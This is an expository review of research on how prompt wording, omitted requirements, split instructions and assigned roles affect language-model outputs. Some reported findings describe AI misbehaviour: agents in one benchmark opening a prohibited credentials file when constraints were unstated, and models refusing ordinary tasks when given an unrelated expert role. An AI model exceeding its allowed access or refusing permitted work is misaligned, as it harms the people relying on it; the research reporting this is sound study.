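Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the average probability, over many rewordings of the prompt, that the model gives input $x$ the label $c$, out of $C$ possible labels. Sensitivity is the normalized entropy of these probabilities, and consistency compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that have the same correct label:

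$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x)$$

$$\text{consistency}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')\right|$$

Suppose a model sorts complaints into "refund promised" and "no refund promised". If it labels a complaint "refund promised" under nine of ten rewordings of the prompt, the complaint's sensitivity is 0.47. If a second complaint with a promised refund gets each label half the time, the consistency between the two is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Errica and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity with high consistency points to a problem with the prompt, because rewording it causes similar mistakes throughout a class. Low consistency may point to the model instead. But a model that labels every complaint "no refund promised" gets perfect scores, with a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

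### Whether people are just as sensitive

If people also change their answers when the instructions change, some of the variation in models may come from the task itself. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested the same instruction changes on human annotators and five open models. The annotators rated how offensive texts were or identified the emotions in them. For each combination of text and instructions, the study collected ten human answers and 100 answers from each model.

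The researchers measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher average for people doesn't show that they were more sensitive, because ten answers give a much noisier distribution than 100. The variation across changes is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so which change was made had a much larger effect on the models' answers.

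New sets of labels affected both groups. Typing errors and reversed label order generally affected people less than models, but reversing the labels still significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and typing errors in the labels significantly changed their answers about emotions. Most of the changes tested were rewordings or additions, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about omissions. However, adding definitions of the task and its labels significantly changed how people rated offensiveness, so the annotators had evidently been applying somewhat different standards without them.

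*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that rewording a prompt generally changed a model's labels more often for texts on which human coders disagreed, though the pattern varied between models. For example, a customer might write that an agent "would see what could be done about the money", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a promised refund. If leaving out an instruction changes the results mainly for complaints like this one, the standard for what counts as a promised refund may need clarifying more than the prompt does.

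Li and colleagues also found that people's and models' answers matched more closely when both had the same instructions. When the company checks an LLM judge against its managers, it should give both the same written definition of a promised refund. Otherwise some disagreement will come from differences in their instructions, and the tester will mistake it for errors by the judge.

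## Which unstated requirements models meet, and which they miss

Whether deleting an instruction does harm depends on how often the model does the right thing without it. Yang and colleagues measured this for 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they used a cyclic design to create 20 prompts, each containing a one-line task description and ten of the requirements, so that each requirement was missing from half of the prompts.

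They ran the prompts on 100 test inputs per task with three models: an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. A Python script or a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked whether each output met each requirement. A person reviewed 1,095 of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts and agreed with 95.6 percent of them.

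Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1. But in 41.1 percent of cases, at least 98 percent of the outputs still met the requirement, so the omission can have lowered the share by two points at most. That is about 740 of 1,800 cases (60 requirements × 3 models × 10 prompts that left the requirement out).

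These rates are for single requirements, but a user needs an output that meets all of them. If a prompt leaves out ten requirements and the model meets each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 82 percent of outputs will meet all ten ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$).

The 98 percent threshold also leaves little room for errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly failed 3 percent of good outputs, a requirement that every output met would score 97 percent and miss the threshold. The human review doesn't show how often this happened, because it sampled passes and failures equally where it could, while most outputs for an easy requirement pass.

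### Which kinds of requirement the models met

The table gives the share of cases in which at least 98 percent of the outputs met an unstated requirement. Each of the three groupings covers all 60 requirements.

| Grouping | Kind of requirement | Number | Met without being stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| | Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| | Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Scope | Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
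| | Conditional | 24 | 22.9% |
| Source | Existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| | Brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| | Errors in sample outputs | 25 | 21.5% |

The format rate is high, but it is based on only five requirements. Two of them were to open with a high-level summary and to avoid special characters, which suit many readers and tasks. Yang and colleagues think that developers have trained such habits into their models. That explanation does not extend to requirements specific to one company, such as writing exactly three bullet points because its form has three fields.

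Conditional requirements did much worse, even though the scoring flattered them by counting a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. If a requirement applies to a share $r$ of the inputs, and the model meets it at rate $m$ when it does apply, the recorded rate is

$$1 - r(1-m)$$

If a requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs, the model can reach the 98 percent threshold while failing on one in ten of those inputs, and if it applies to 2 percent, the model can fail on all of them. So the 22.9 percent figure is probably too high. The refund rule in the complaint prompt is one of these requirements that apply to only some inputs.

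More surprisingly, models met the requirements that developers had written in existing prompts nearly two-thirds of the time, even when those requirements were left out. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts often contain redundant instructions and that developers struggle to identify the ones a model needs. Some of the difference arises because few of the developers' requirements were conditional and some were as basic as writing in English or explaining what a piece of code is for.

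The requirements from sample outputs were almost certain to be hard, since the researchers found them by looking for mistakes that smaller models had made. The overall figure of 41.1 percent therefore depends on the mix of requirements. It would have been 65.2 percent with only the developers' requirements and 21.5 percent with only those from sample outputs. The overall figure is not an estimate of how often a model will make up for an instruction missing from somebody else's prompt.

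### The same omission in different prompts

A model that met an unstated requirement with one prompt often missed it with another. The standard deviation across prompts averaged 8.9 percentage points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of this variation came from conflicting requirements. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe error handling. When Yang and colleagues excluded these requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

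The prompts differed in their other requirements, which must have influenced what models did by default. Results varied widely for safety guidelines for people traveling alone, for example. A model might well give some safety advice when asked for tips for inexperienced travelers but not when asked for local regulations. In the complaint prompt, an instruction to list "everything the company has agreed to" could make the refund rule unnecessary, and deleting that instruction later could make the rule necessary again.

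### Newer models

Yang and colleagues published the paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but all three models in the main experiment had come out by early 2025. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the test on health advice and lesson plans. The models met 83.6 percent of stated requirements and 59.5 percent of unstated ones, a gap of 24.1 points, compared with 22.6 in the main experiment. The models reached the 98 percent threshold in only 25.1 percent of cases. The researchers report that their findings also held for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025.

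In a related experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. It paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and run the tools it calls. Each of the 48 tasks had a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

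The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. Completion meant producing the required result by the required steps, and compliance meant respecting the restrictions in the full version, whether or not the agent had been told about them. In one task, an agent that set the right permissions on a folder still failed on compliance if it had opened a prohibited credentials file.

When the goal was unclear or missing, completion fell by 57.2 points. When the constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points but compliance fell by 73.0, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have noticed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues deliberately put tools for breaking the rules in the environments, so violations should be less common in ordinary work. The agents also had little chance of inferring some of the restrictions. A more capable model can work out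 what most people would want, but not that one company has put a particular file off limits, unless something in its context indicates this.

### When the longer prompt asks for something else

Comparisons between short and long prompts can exaggerate the harm done by omissions. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared "raw" prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions improved using a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the context and the answer format. The raw prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8 and the checklist prompts 7.50. A third condition, in which the model asked up to three questions before answering, averaged 6.67.

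Each average covers 24 outputs, one each from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on eight tasks in summarization, explanation, planning and coding. Ghosh doesn't say which versions of these systems were used. One person ran each system, and the research team scored the outputs knowing which prompt had produced each one. The rubric gives zero to two points each for completing the task, correctness, compliance with the stated requirements, and clarity.

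The longer prompts added details of the task itself, as well as a role, context and format. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input." The improved version asked for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and capitals. Nobody could have inferred the palindrome check from the raw prompt. If the scorers expected one, the raw outputs were bound to fail; otherwise, the scorers were comparing answers to two different tasks, one vague and one precise. Coding also had the largest score gap of the four task types, 4.67 against 7.83.

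The compliance score has a similar problem, because the raw prompts stated almost no requirements to comply with. A scorer with the checklist in mind might take points off a summary for exceeding 100 words, a limit that appears only in the longer prompt. One who graded strictly by the raw prompt would have little reason to take any off. Ghosh's description of the rubric doesn't show which standard was used.

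Scores for the individual outputs show how much the apparent effect depends on the standard:

| Standard | Raw prompts | Checklist prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 ("acceptable") | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8 points |
| At least 6 ("strong") | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 38 points |
| 8 ("flawless") | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 58 points |

On the rubric, 92 percent of the raw outputs were rated acceptable. Two outputs failed with the raw prompt and passed with the checklist, and none did the reverse, a difference that is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.5). The checklist probably made the outputs better on average, but it had much less room to make unacceptable outputs acceptable.

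Ghosh also found that the checklist prompts used fewer tokens in total, averaging 683 against 962 for the raw prompts, because more specific requests often led to shorter answers. Most of the difference comes from one coding task, where Grok and Claude each wrote more than 4,600 tokens in response to the raw prompt. Without those two pairs of outputs, the averages are about 557 for the checklist prompts and 615 for the raw prompts.

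A larger experiment separated the layout of a request from its content more carefully. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write a Python program with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest free meeting times, and its description mentioned "typical working hours" without defining them. A third of the participants wrote whatever prompts they liked. Another third first filled in a light template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest had a fuller template that also asked for edge cases, prohibited behavior, tie-breaking rules, and invariants, which are properties that must hold on every run.

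The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Compared with no template, the light template reduced failures by 8.7 percent and the fuller one by 47.2 percent. Failures caused by unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5 percent. Nobody gave the participants the missing requirements, so the fuller template helped by making them decide on details they would otherwise have left to the model. It may also have led them to check the code more carefully, which would have reduced failures even with the same prompts. Some "failures" may have been reasonable choices, since the hidden tests partly reflect which rules the researchers considered plausible.

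Participants without the fuller template overestimated how well their programs would do by about 23 percentage points, even though they had already written their own tests and confirmed that the programs passed. Someone who doesn't think of a requirement when writing the prompt is unlikely to test for it either.

### When every run makes the same mistake

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that running a prompt several times often fails to reveal gaps in requests for code. The method relies on the model interpreting an ambiguous request differently across runs, so that its outputs disagree.

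One example task is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. On every trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. This was wrong because the task's tests require the largest whole number, although both readings are sensible.

Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs for each task at a temperature of 0.8 and ran them all on the same test inputs. They call the result a "detrimental semantic collapse" if all ten programs behaved identically and none was correct. The tasks were Python problems from MBPP (short tasks for beginners), HumanEval (short functions) and LiveCodeBench (competition problems). They also used versions of the descriptions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini produced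 a detrimental semantic collapse. Its "underspecified" MBPP descriptions are the incomplete ones.

| Problems | Original description | Underspecified description |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

The other two models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. Across all three models, the rate with the original descriptions was 10 to 16 percent on MBPP, just over 3 percent or higher on HumanEval, and 18 to 32 percent on LiveCodeBench. With ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate on MBPP rose to between 23 and 55 percent.

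LiveCodeBench had the highest rate with the original descriptions, but removing information from them changed almost nothing. Its problems are hard, so a model can make the same mistake every time even when the description is complete. Descriptions in both LiveCodeBench and HumanEval also include sample inputs and outputs, which can replace some of the missing text. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that earlier studies found 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval overlaps directly with training data, so a model may also fill gaps in some HumanEval descriptions from memory.

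Repeated attempts didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39.1 percent of the incomplete MBPP problems on a single attempt and 47.6 percent at least once in 25 attempts. With the original descriptions, it solved 79.7 percent and 85.2 percent. The model failed all 25 attempts on just over half of the incomplete problems, whereas it would have solved almost all of them if every attempt had an independent 39.1 percent chance of success.

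Taking more samples exposes some hidden alternatives. With GPT-4.1 mini and the original MBPP descriptions, the collapse rate fell from 19.6 percent with five samples to 8.5 percent with 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced it from 15.1 to 11.1 percent at no extra cost. The formula for finding violations also applies to alternative readings. Ten samples give a 95 percent chance of revealing an alternative that appears in about 26 percent of outputs or more. For one that appears in 1 percent, the tester needs about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if those samples all share one reading, it may be wrong. The tester still has to compare it with what the user wants, which for the complaint summaries means checking for the refund itself.

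The omissions in these experiments were artificial, and those in the altered descriptions were chosen because they would allow several readings. Real users may more often leave out details that matter less. But disagreement rose by a factor of 2.79 on average when the descriptions were underspecified, so a tester who sees repeated runs disagree has a good reason to look for a missing requirement. The tester still needs some other check when the runs agree.

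### Supplying the missing details later

In a chat, a person can leave something out, look at the answer and then add the missing detail. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether this works as well as giving every detail at the start. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a second model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. One instruction was a school mathematics problem that asks how long Jay needs to end up with 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes.

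The split version first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come later. A model given the rate and the target first may answer three hours. It then has to revise its answer to five when the melting is added, because eight of the 20 snowballs Jay makes each hour melt.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, the newest from early 2025. Average performance fell from about 90 percent when models received the whole instruction at once to 65 percent when they received it in pieces. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 percent for writing code and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent for writing database queries. The scoring was lenient toward the longer conversations, since a model could attempt an answer after each turn and needed only one correct attempt to succeed.

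To check that splitting the instructions hadn't damaged them, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The models performed 95.1 percent as well as they did with the original instructions, so most of the loss came from receiving the information over several turns. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instructions over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

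The models' best results declined less than their consistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi ran ten conversations and used the 90th percentile score to measure best-case performance, which fell by an average of 16 percent. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, their measure of unreliability, rose by 112 percent. The models often gave a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept parts of that solution after the user had supplied the facts. With the temperature set to zero, good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points.

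Restating everything at the end of the conversation helped only partly. Averaged over four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 percent when it received the pieces one at a time, 76.6 percent when the user then repeated them all in a final message, and 90.9 percent when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The last two prompts contain the same information, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points. With these models, an employee who noticed that a complaint summary left out the refund would have done better by adding the rule to the original prompt and starting a new chat than by correcting the summary in the same one.

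The user in these conversations was a program that revealed facts in small pieces. It never objected to a wrong answer, as a person might, but it always supplied every fact eventually, which real users may not do. Models released since may handle such conversations better.

### Asking or assuming

A model could avoid some of these problems by asking about a missing detail before answering. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing any mention of the person or thing each question was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7 percent of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent when the questions were complete.

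*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents, including configurations of Claude Code and Codex, on 69 kinds of request for software operations work. It varied how clearly the requests identified the intended action, its target and how much the action might affect. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the request left the target ambiguous. Signs that an action could have wide effects made little difference to what they did.

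It can help to make deciding whether to ask for missing information a separate step. *Ask or Assume* (2026) used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with important context removed from the descriptions. A standard single agent fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs. A system that separated the search for missing information from the writing of code, using the OpenHands agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 69.4 percent, which was closer to the performance of agents given the full descriptions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

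A system's rule for when to ask a question determines which omissions it can catch. Richter and Papadakis simulated a method that samples several programs and asks a question only if they behave differently. With the incomplete MBPP descriptions, questions raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 32.7 to 51.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent with the original descriptions. For 32.3 percent of the problems, all the programs implemented the same wrong interpretation, so the system never asked. Its questions could also fail to address the missing requirement, because they concerned only the differences between the sampled programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, even if the description left out something else.

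Huang and colleagues estimated how much their agents' requests for clarification could have achieved if someone had answered them. Their method replaces the result of every run that asked with the same agent's average success rate on the complete task:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of runs that asked} \times (\text{success with full information} - \text{success of those runs})$$

Suppose an agent asks a question and stops without finishing in 40 percent of runs, and succeeds in 70 percent of runs when given the complete task. The estimated gain from answering its questions is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0), or 28 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the answers would supply everything that was missing.

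The estimated gains from answers came mostly from unfinished work, and most constraint violations would have remained. An agent can notice that it has no goal, but it has no obvious reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't know exists. Similarly, nothing prompts the model to ask about the missing refund rule, because it can write a complete summary without that rule.

### What was missing from rejected code edits

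The experiments described so far deliberately removed information from prompts. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) examined what Google's developers left out while working. The developers used a tool called Transform Code, which changes selected code according to a short request, typically a sentence of 15 words or fewer. The researchers collected requests that had led to unsatisfactory edits, partly by looking for developers who had sent the same request twice, and compared each edit with what the developer eventually wanted.

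They sorted the information missing from 72 requests into five categories. A request could belong to two of them, and five of the requests seemed to lack nothing.

| Missing information | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific details | 28 | "fill result vector", without the vector's type |
| How to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p", without the syntax to use |
| The goal | 12 | "make it simpler", without what had to stay the same |
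| Background on the codebase | 11 | "add [library]", without where to find the library |
| Where to make the change | 6 | "surround values with #", without which values |

Most of these omissions concern the substance of the change. Vague goals were less common than missing details but harder to repair. Nam and colleagues note that a request such as "make it simpler" can still succeed if the developer wants the most likely edit for that code. When the developer wants something else, the request gives the tool almost no information about what that is.

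A language model that had seen the desired edits rewrote the 72 requests, and 43 of the new versions (60 percent) produced the edit the developer wanted. Incomplete prompts therefore didn't cause every failure, although seeing the desired edit made it easier to write a prompt that produced it. The researchers also built AutoPrompter, which doesn't see the desired edit and tries to infer the missing information from the surrounding code. It corrected about 27 percent of 33 other unsatisfactory edits. The later conference version, *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*, reports the same figure. Evidently, the code contained some of the information developers had left out, but the original editing tool hadn't used it.

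The researchers selected only unsatisfactory edits, so their counts can't show how often leaving out a detail does harm. Many equally brief requests may have worked. The researchers also excluded requests for only documentation or simple renaming, where it was hard to say why the developer had been dissatisfied.

Developers rarely supplied the missing information after a bad edit. When they rejected an edit, they most often began typing the change themselves, and in 24 percent of cases they sent another request. About 7 percent of roughly 100,000 requests were exact repeats of the previous one, and when developers reworded a request, they usually changed little. An exact repeat may lead the model to a different interpretation, but it doesn't tell the model which one the developer wants.

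## Leaving out the role

Unlike the details missing from those code edits, a role such as "You are an experienced customer-service analyst" adds little information about the task itself, and about seven in ten of the application templates that Mao and colleagues examined have no role at all. A role, which researchers often call a persona, could still affect an output in four ways:

| Possible effect | Example | Does the question usually reveal it? |
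|---|---|---|
| Names the domain | "You are a cardiologist", before a question about chest pain | Yes, through its subject |
| Sets tone and depth | An answer written for a specialist, not a patient | Partly, if the wording suggests who is asking |
| Changes caution | The model recommends emergency care more readily | Rarely |
| Raises accuracy | "You are a world-class physicist" | It doesn't need to, since nearly every user wants a correct answer |

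In the complaint prompt, "customer complaint" already names the domain and "for a manager" suggests the tone, so the role adds little except the claim of experience.

### Do expert roles raise accuracy?

Early studies had conflicting results. *mimeo* (2026) describes one in which role-play prompts improved reasoning without worked examples, and another, ExpertPrompting, in which GPT-4 preferred answers written under a "distinguished expert" identity. But *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a study of 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions in which adding a role did not improve accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from weak experiments. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI models and some had not compared their prompts with a version without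 a role.

Developers' advice has changed too. An older Anthropic guide listed "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of giving the model a role. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, whose example uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5, recommends a role to focus the model's "behavior and tone".

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about accuracy directly on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1.

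The experiment had twelve prompt conditions: a baseline, eight experts in different fields, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Even the baseline had a system prompt calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what a specific role adds to a generic one.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which, for example, gained 8.9 points when told it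 was an engineering expert.

Low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all three made o4-mini less accurate, and the toddler role also hurt GPT-4o. This difference from expert roles makes sense if a model already tries to answer correctly by default. An expert role then adds no new instruction, while a toddler role adds one that the model partly follows. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

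The confidence intervals for the two gains above extend about six or seven points to either side, so a loss or gain of a few points on a particular model could easily have gone undetected. Basil and colleagues also found large gains and losses on individual questions, which mostly canceled out in the averages.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 tasks. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Giving the model an irrelevant name or favorite color lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the effect of a typical name because the researchers took the worst result from twelve names or six colors.

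When a role raises accuracy, the expertise it describes may not be the reason. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), all ten roles tested raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The professor role added 12.8 points, but even the least helpful role added 8.1. Two other models, including the larger Llama 3.3, became less accurate with roles.

### Deeper but less clear

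Accuracy is only part of what a user may want from an open-ended answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology under four conditions:

- no role
- a generic expert role, such as "You are an expert economist"
- a role that a program picked from a set of 38 by its similarity to the question
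- a role that a second model picked from a shortlist of the most similar ones

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria, without being given the condition that produced each one. The table leaves out the third condition, which had the lowest average.

| Criterion | No role | Generic expert | Role picked by a model | Change from no role to picked role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
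| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 | −0.346 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 | −0.041 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 | −0.008 |

The average barely moves because the three gains add up to 0.432 and the three losses to 0.436. (The plain mean of the six scores is 4.330 in both cases. Xiao and colleagues evidently calculated their averages differently, but the change is negligible either way.) Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the role did nothing, when it had made the answers deeper and harder to read.

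Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader. If a reader cares only about depth and clarity, and gives depth a weight of $w$ and clarity the rest, the picked role is better when

$$0.285\,w > 0.346\,(1-w)$$

which means $w$ must be above about 0.55. A specialist might well put that much weight on depth, but a patient probably wouldn't.

The overall average also doesn't show that the picked role affected two kinds of question differently. On advisory questions, which ask what to do (for example, whether to worry about chest pain that has lasted three days), the role raised the average from 4.376 to 4.403. On conceptual questions, which ask for an explanation (for example, how higher interest rates bring down inflation), it lowered the average from 4.435 to 4.319. The loss was about four times as large as the gain, but there were three times as many advisory questions, so the two nearly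 canceled out.

The experiment's design caused some of the loss of clarity. Xiao and colleagues wrote their 38 roles to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so deleting one removes a style instruction as well as a job title. The generic expert role reduced clarity only about half as much. The picked roles also led to longer answers, which LLM judges may wrongly rate as deeper. In addition, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024.

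### What roles do to newer models

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They started from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and wrote two versions of each request, with and without the role. Both versions ended with the same one to three constraints that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of sentences. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

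| Model | Constraints met without role | Constraints met with role | Change in expert depth (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 |

All eight models met the constraints less often with a role, by 17 to 30 points. So if the standard includes such constraints, the omission effect of the role is negative.

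In one example, a user wanted a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. With the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and notes containing four commas, along with a remark that the pattern itself had none.

The gains in depth are less certain than the losses in compliance. A program checked whether answers met the constraints, and differences in length explained almost none of the decline in compliance. Depth was scored by a language model, and the size of the gain depended on which model did the scoring. When four judges scored the same 200 pairs of answers, the gain was 0.35 with the main judge, a Qwen model, but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. When Ji and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the average gain among the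 Qwen models tested also fell, from 0.97 to 0.46.

The requests also came from people who had chosen to assign a role, so a role may have suited these tasks better than it suits most tasks. All the models were available by May 2026, and later models may follow constraints better when given a role.

### Caution and refusals

A role can change how readily a model raises an alarm, and this can look like a change in accuracy. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Giving the models the role of an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 points, but often lowered it on primary-care cases, by around 10 points.

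The models didn't need to know more medicine to do better on the emergencies. Medical roles made them recommend emergency care more often, by up to 21 points, and this helps with patients who need it and hurts with those who don't. Suppose a model sees 100 urgent and 100 routine cases. These numbers are invented:

| | Urgent cases right | Routine cases right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
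| Without role | 70 | 80 | 75% |
| With role | 90 | 60 | 75% |

Overall accuracy is the same, but a hospital that considers a missed emergency much worse than an unnecessary visit would want the role. Here the role shows how the user weighs the two kinds of mistake, which isn't in the description of a patient.

However, a role is an unreliable way to tell a model how cautious to be. Abdullahi and colleagues also compared a "cautious" emergency physician with a "bold" one. One model recommended emergency care for 72 percent of patients in the cautious role and 69 percent in the bold role, but another recommended it for 85 percent in the cautious role and 87 percent in the bold role. With an explicit rule, such as "If in doubt, recommend emergency care", the user would at least state what they want.

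Roles can also affect whether a model answers at all. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually because it said it lacked the expertise. Ji and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model refused to write a medical case study that was to include references to images, but wrote a detailed one when the request included the role "Medical Researcher". That case study contained unsupported citations, so the refusal may have been the better result.

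### Models that follow instructions more closely

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve roles on six open models. Their results complicate the idea that a model trained to follow instructions well should cope better with an incomplete prompt. They also developed PRISM, which trains a model to behave as if it had a role only when the role helps.

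The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for three instruction-tuned models when the role matched the type of task. They consider Mistral the least tuned to follow system prompts and Llama the most. MMLU tests knowledge, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The refusal rate is the average share of harmful requests that the model refused across three safety tests.

| Model | MMLU, without → with role | Harmful requests refused | MT-Bench |
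|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 85.5% → 87.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 60.3% → 67.3% | 7.56 → 7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 52.9% → 62.0% | 7.23 → 7.46 |

The more a model was tuned to follow system prompts, the more the role changed its results on knowledge and refusals, for better or worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens behavior learned in instruction tuning, such as refusing harmful requests, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining.

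Llama's large drop on MMLU should be interpreted with some caution. Its score in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the role for those questions was a "helpful assistant", not an expert. Its scores in the other three subject groups fell by 6 to 15 points. The researchers also scored MMLU by the probabilities of the answer letters, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity. Basil and colleagues found much smaller effects in larger models.

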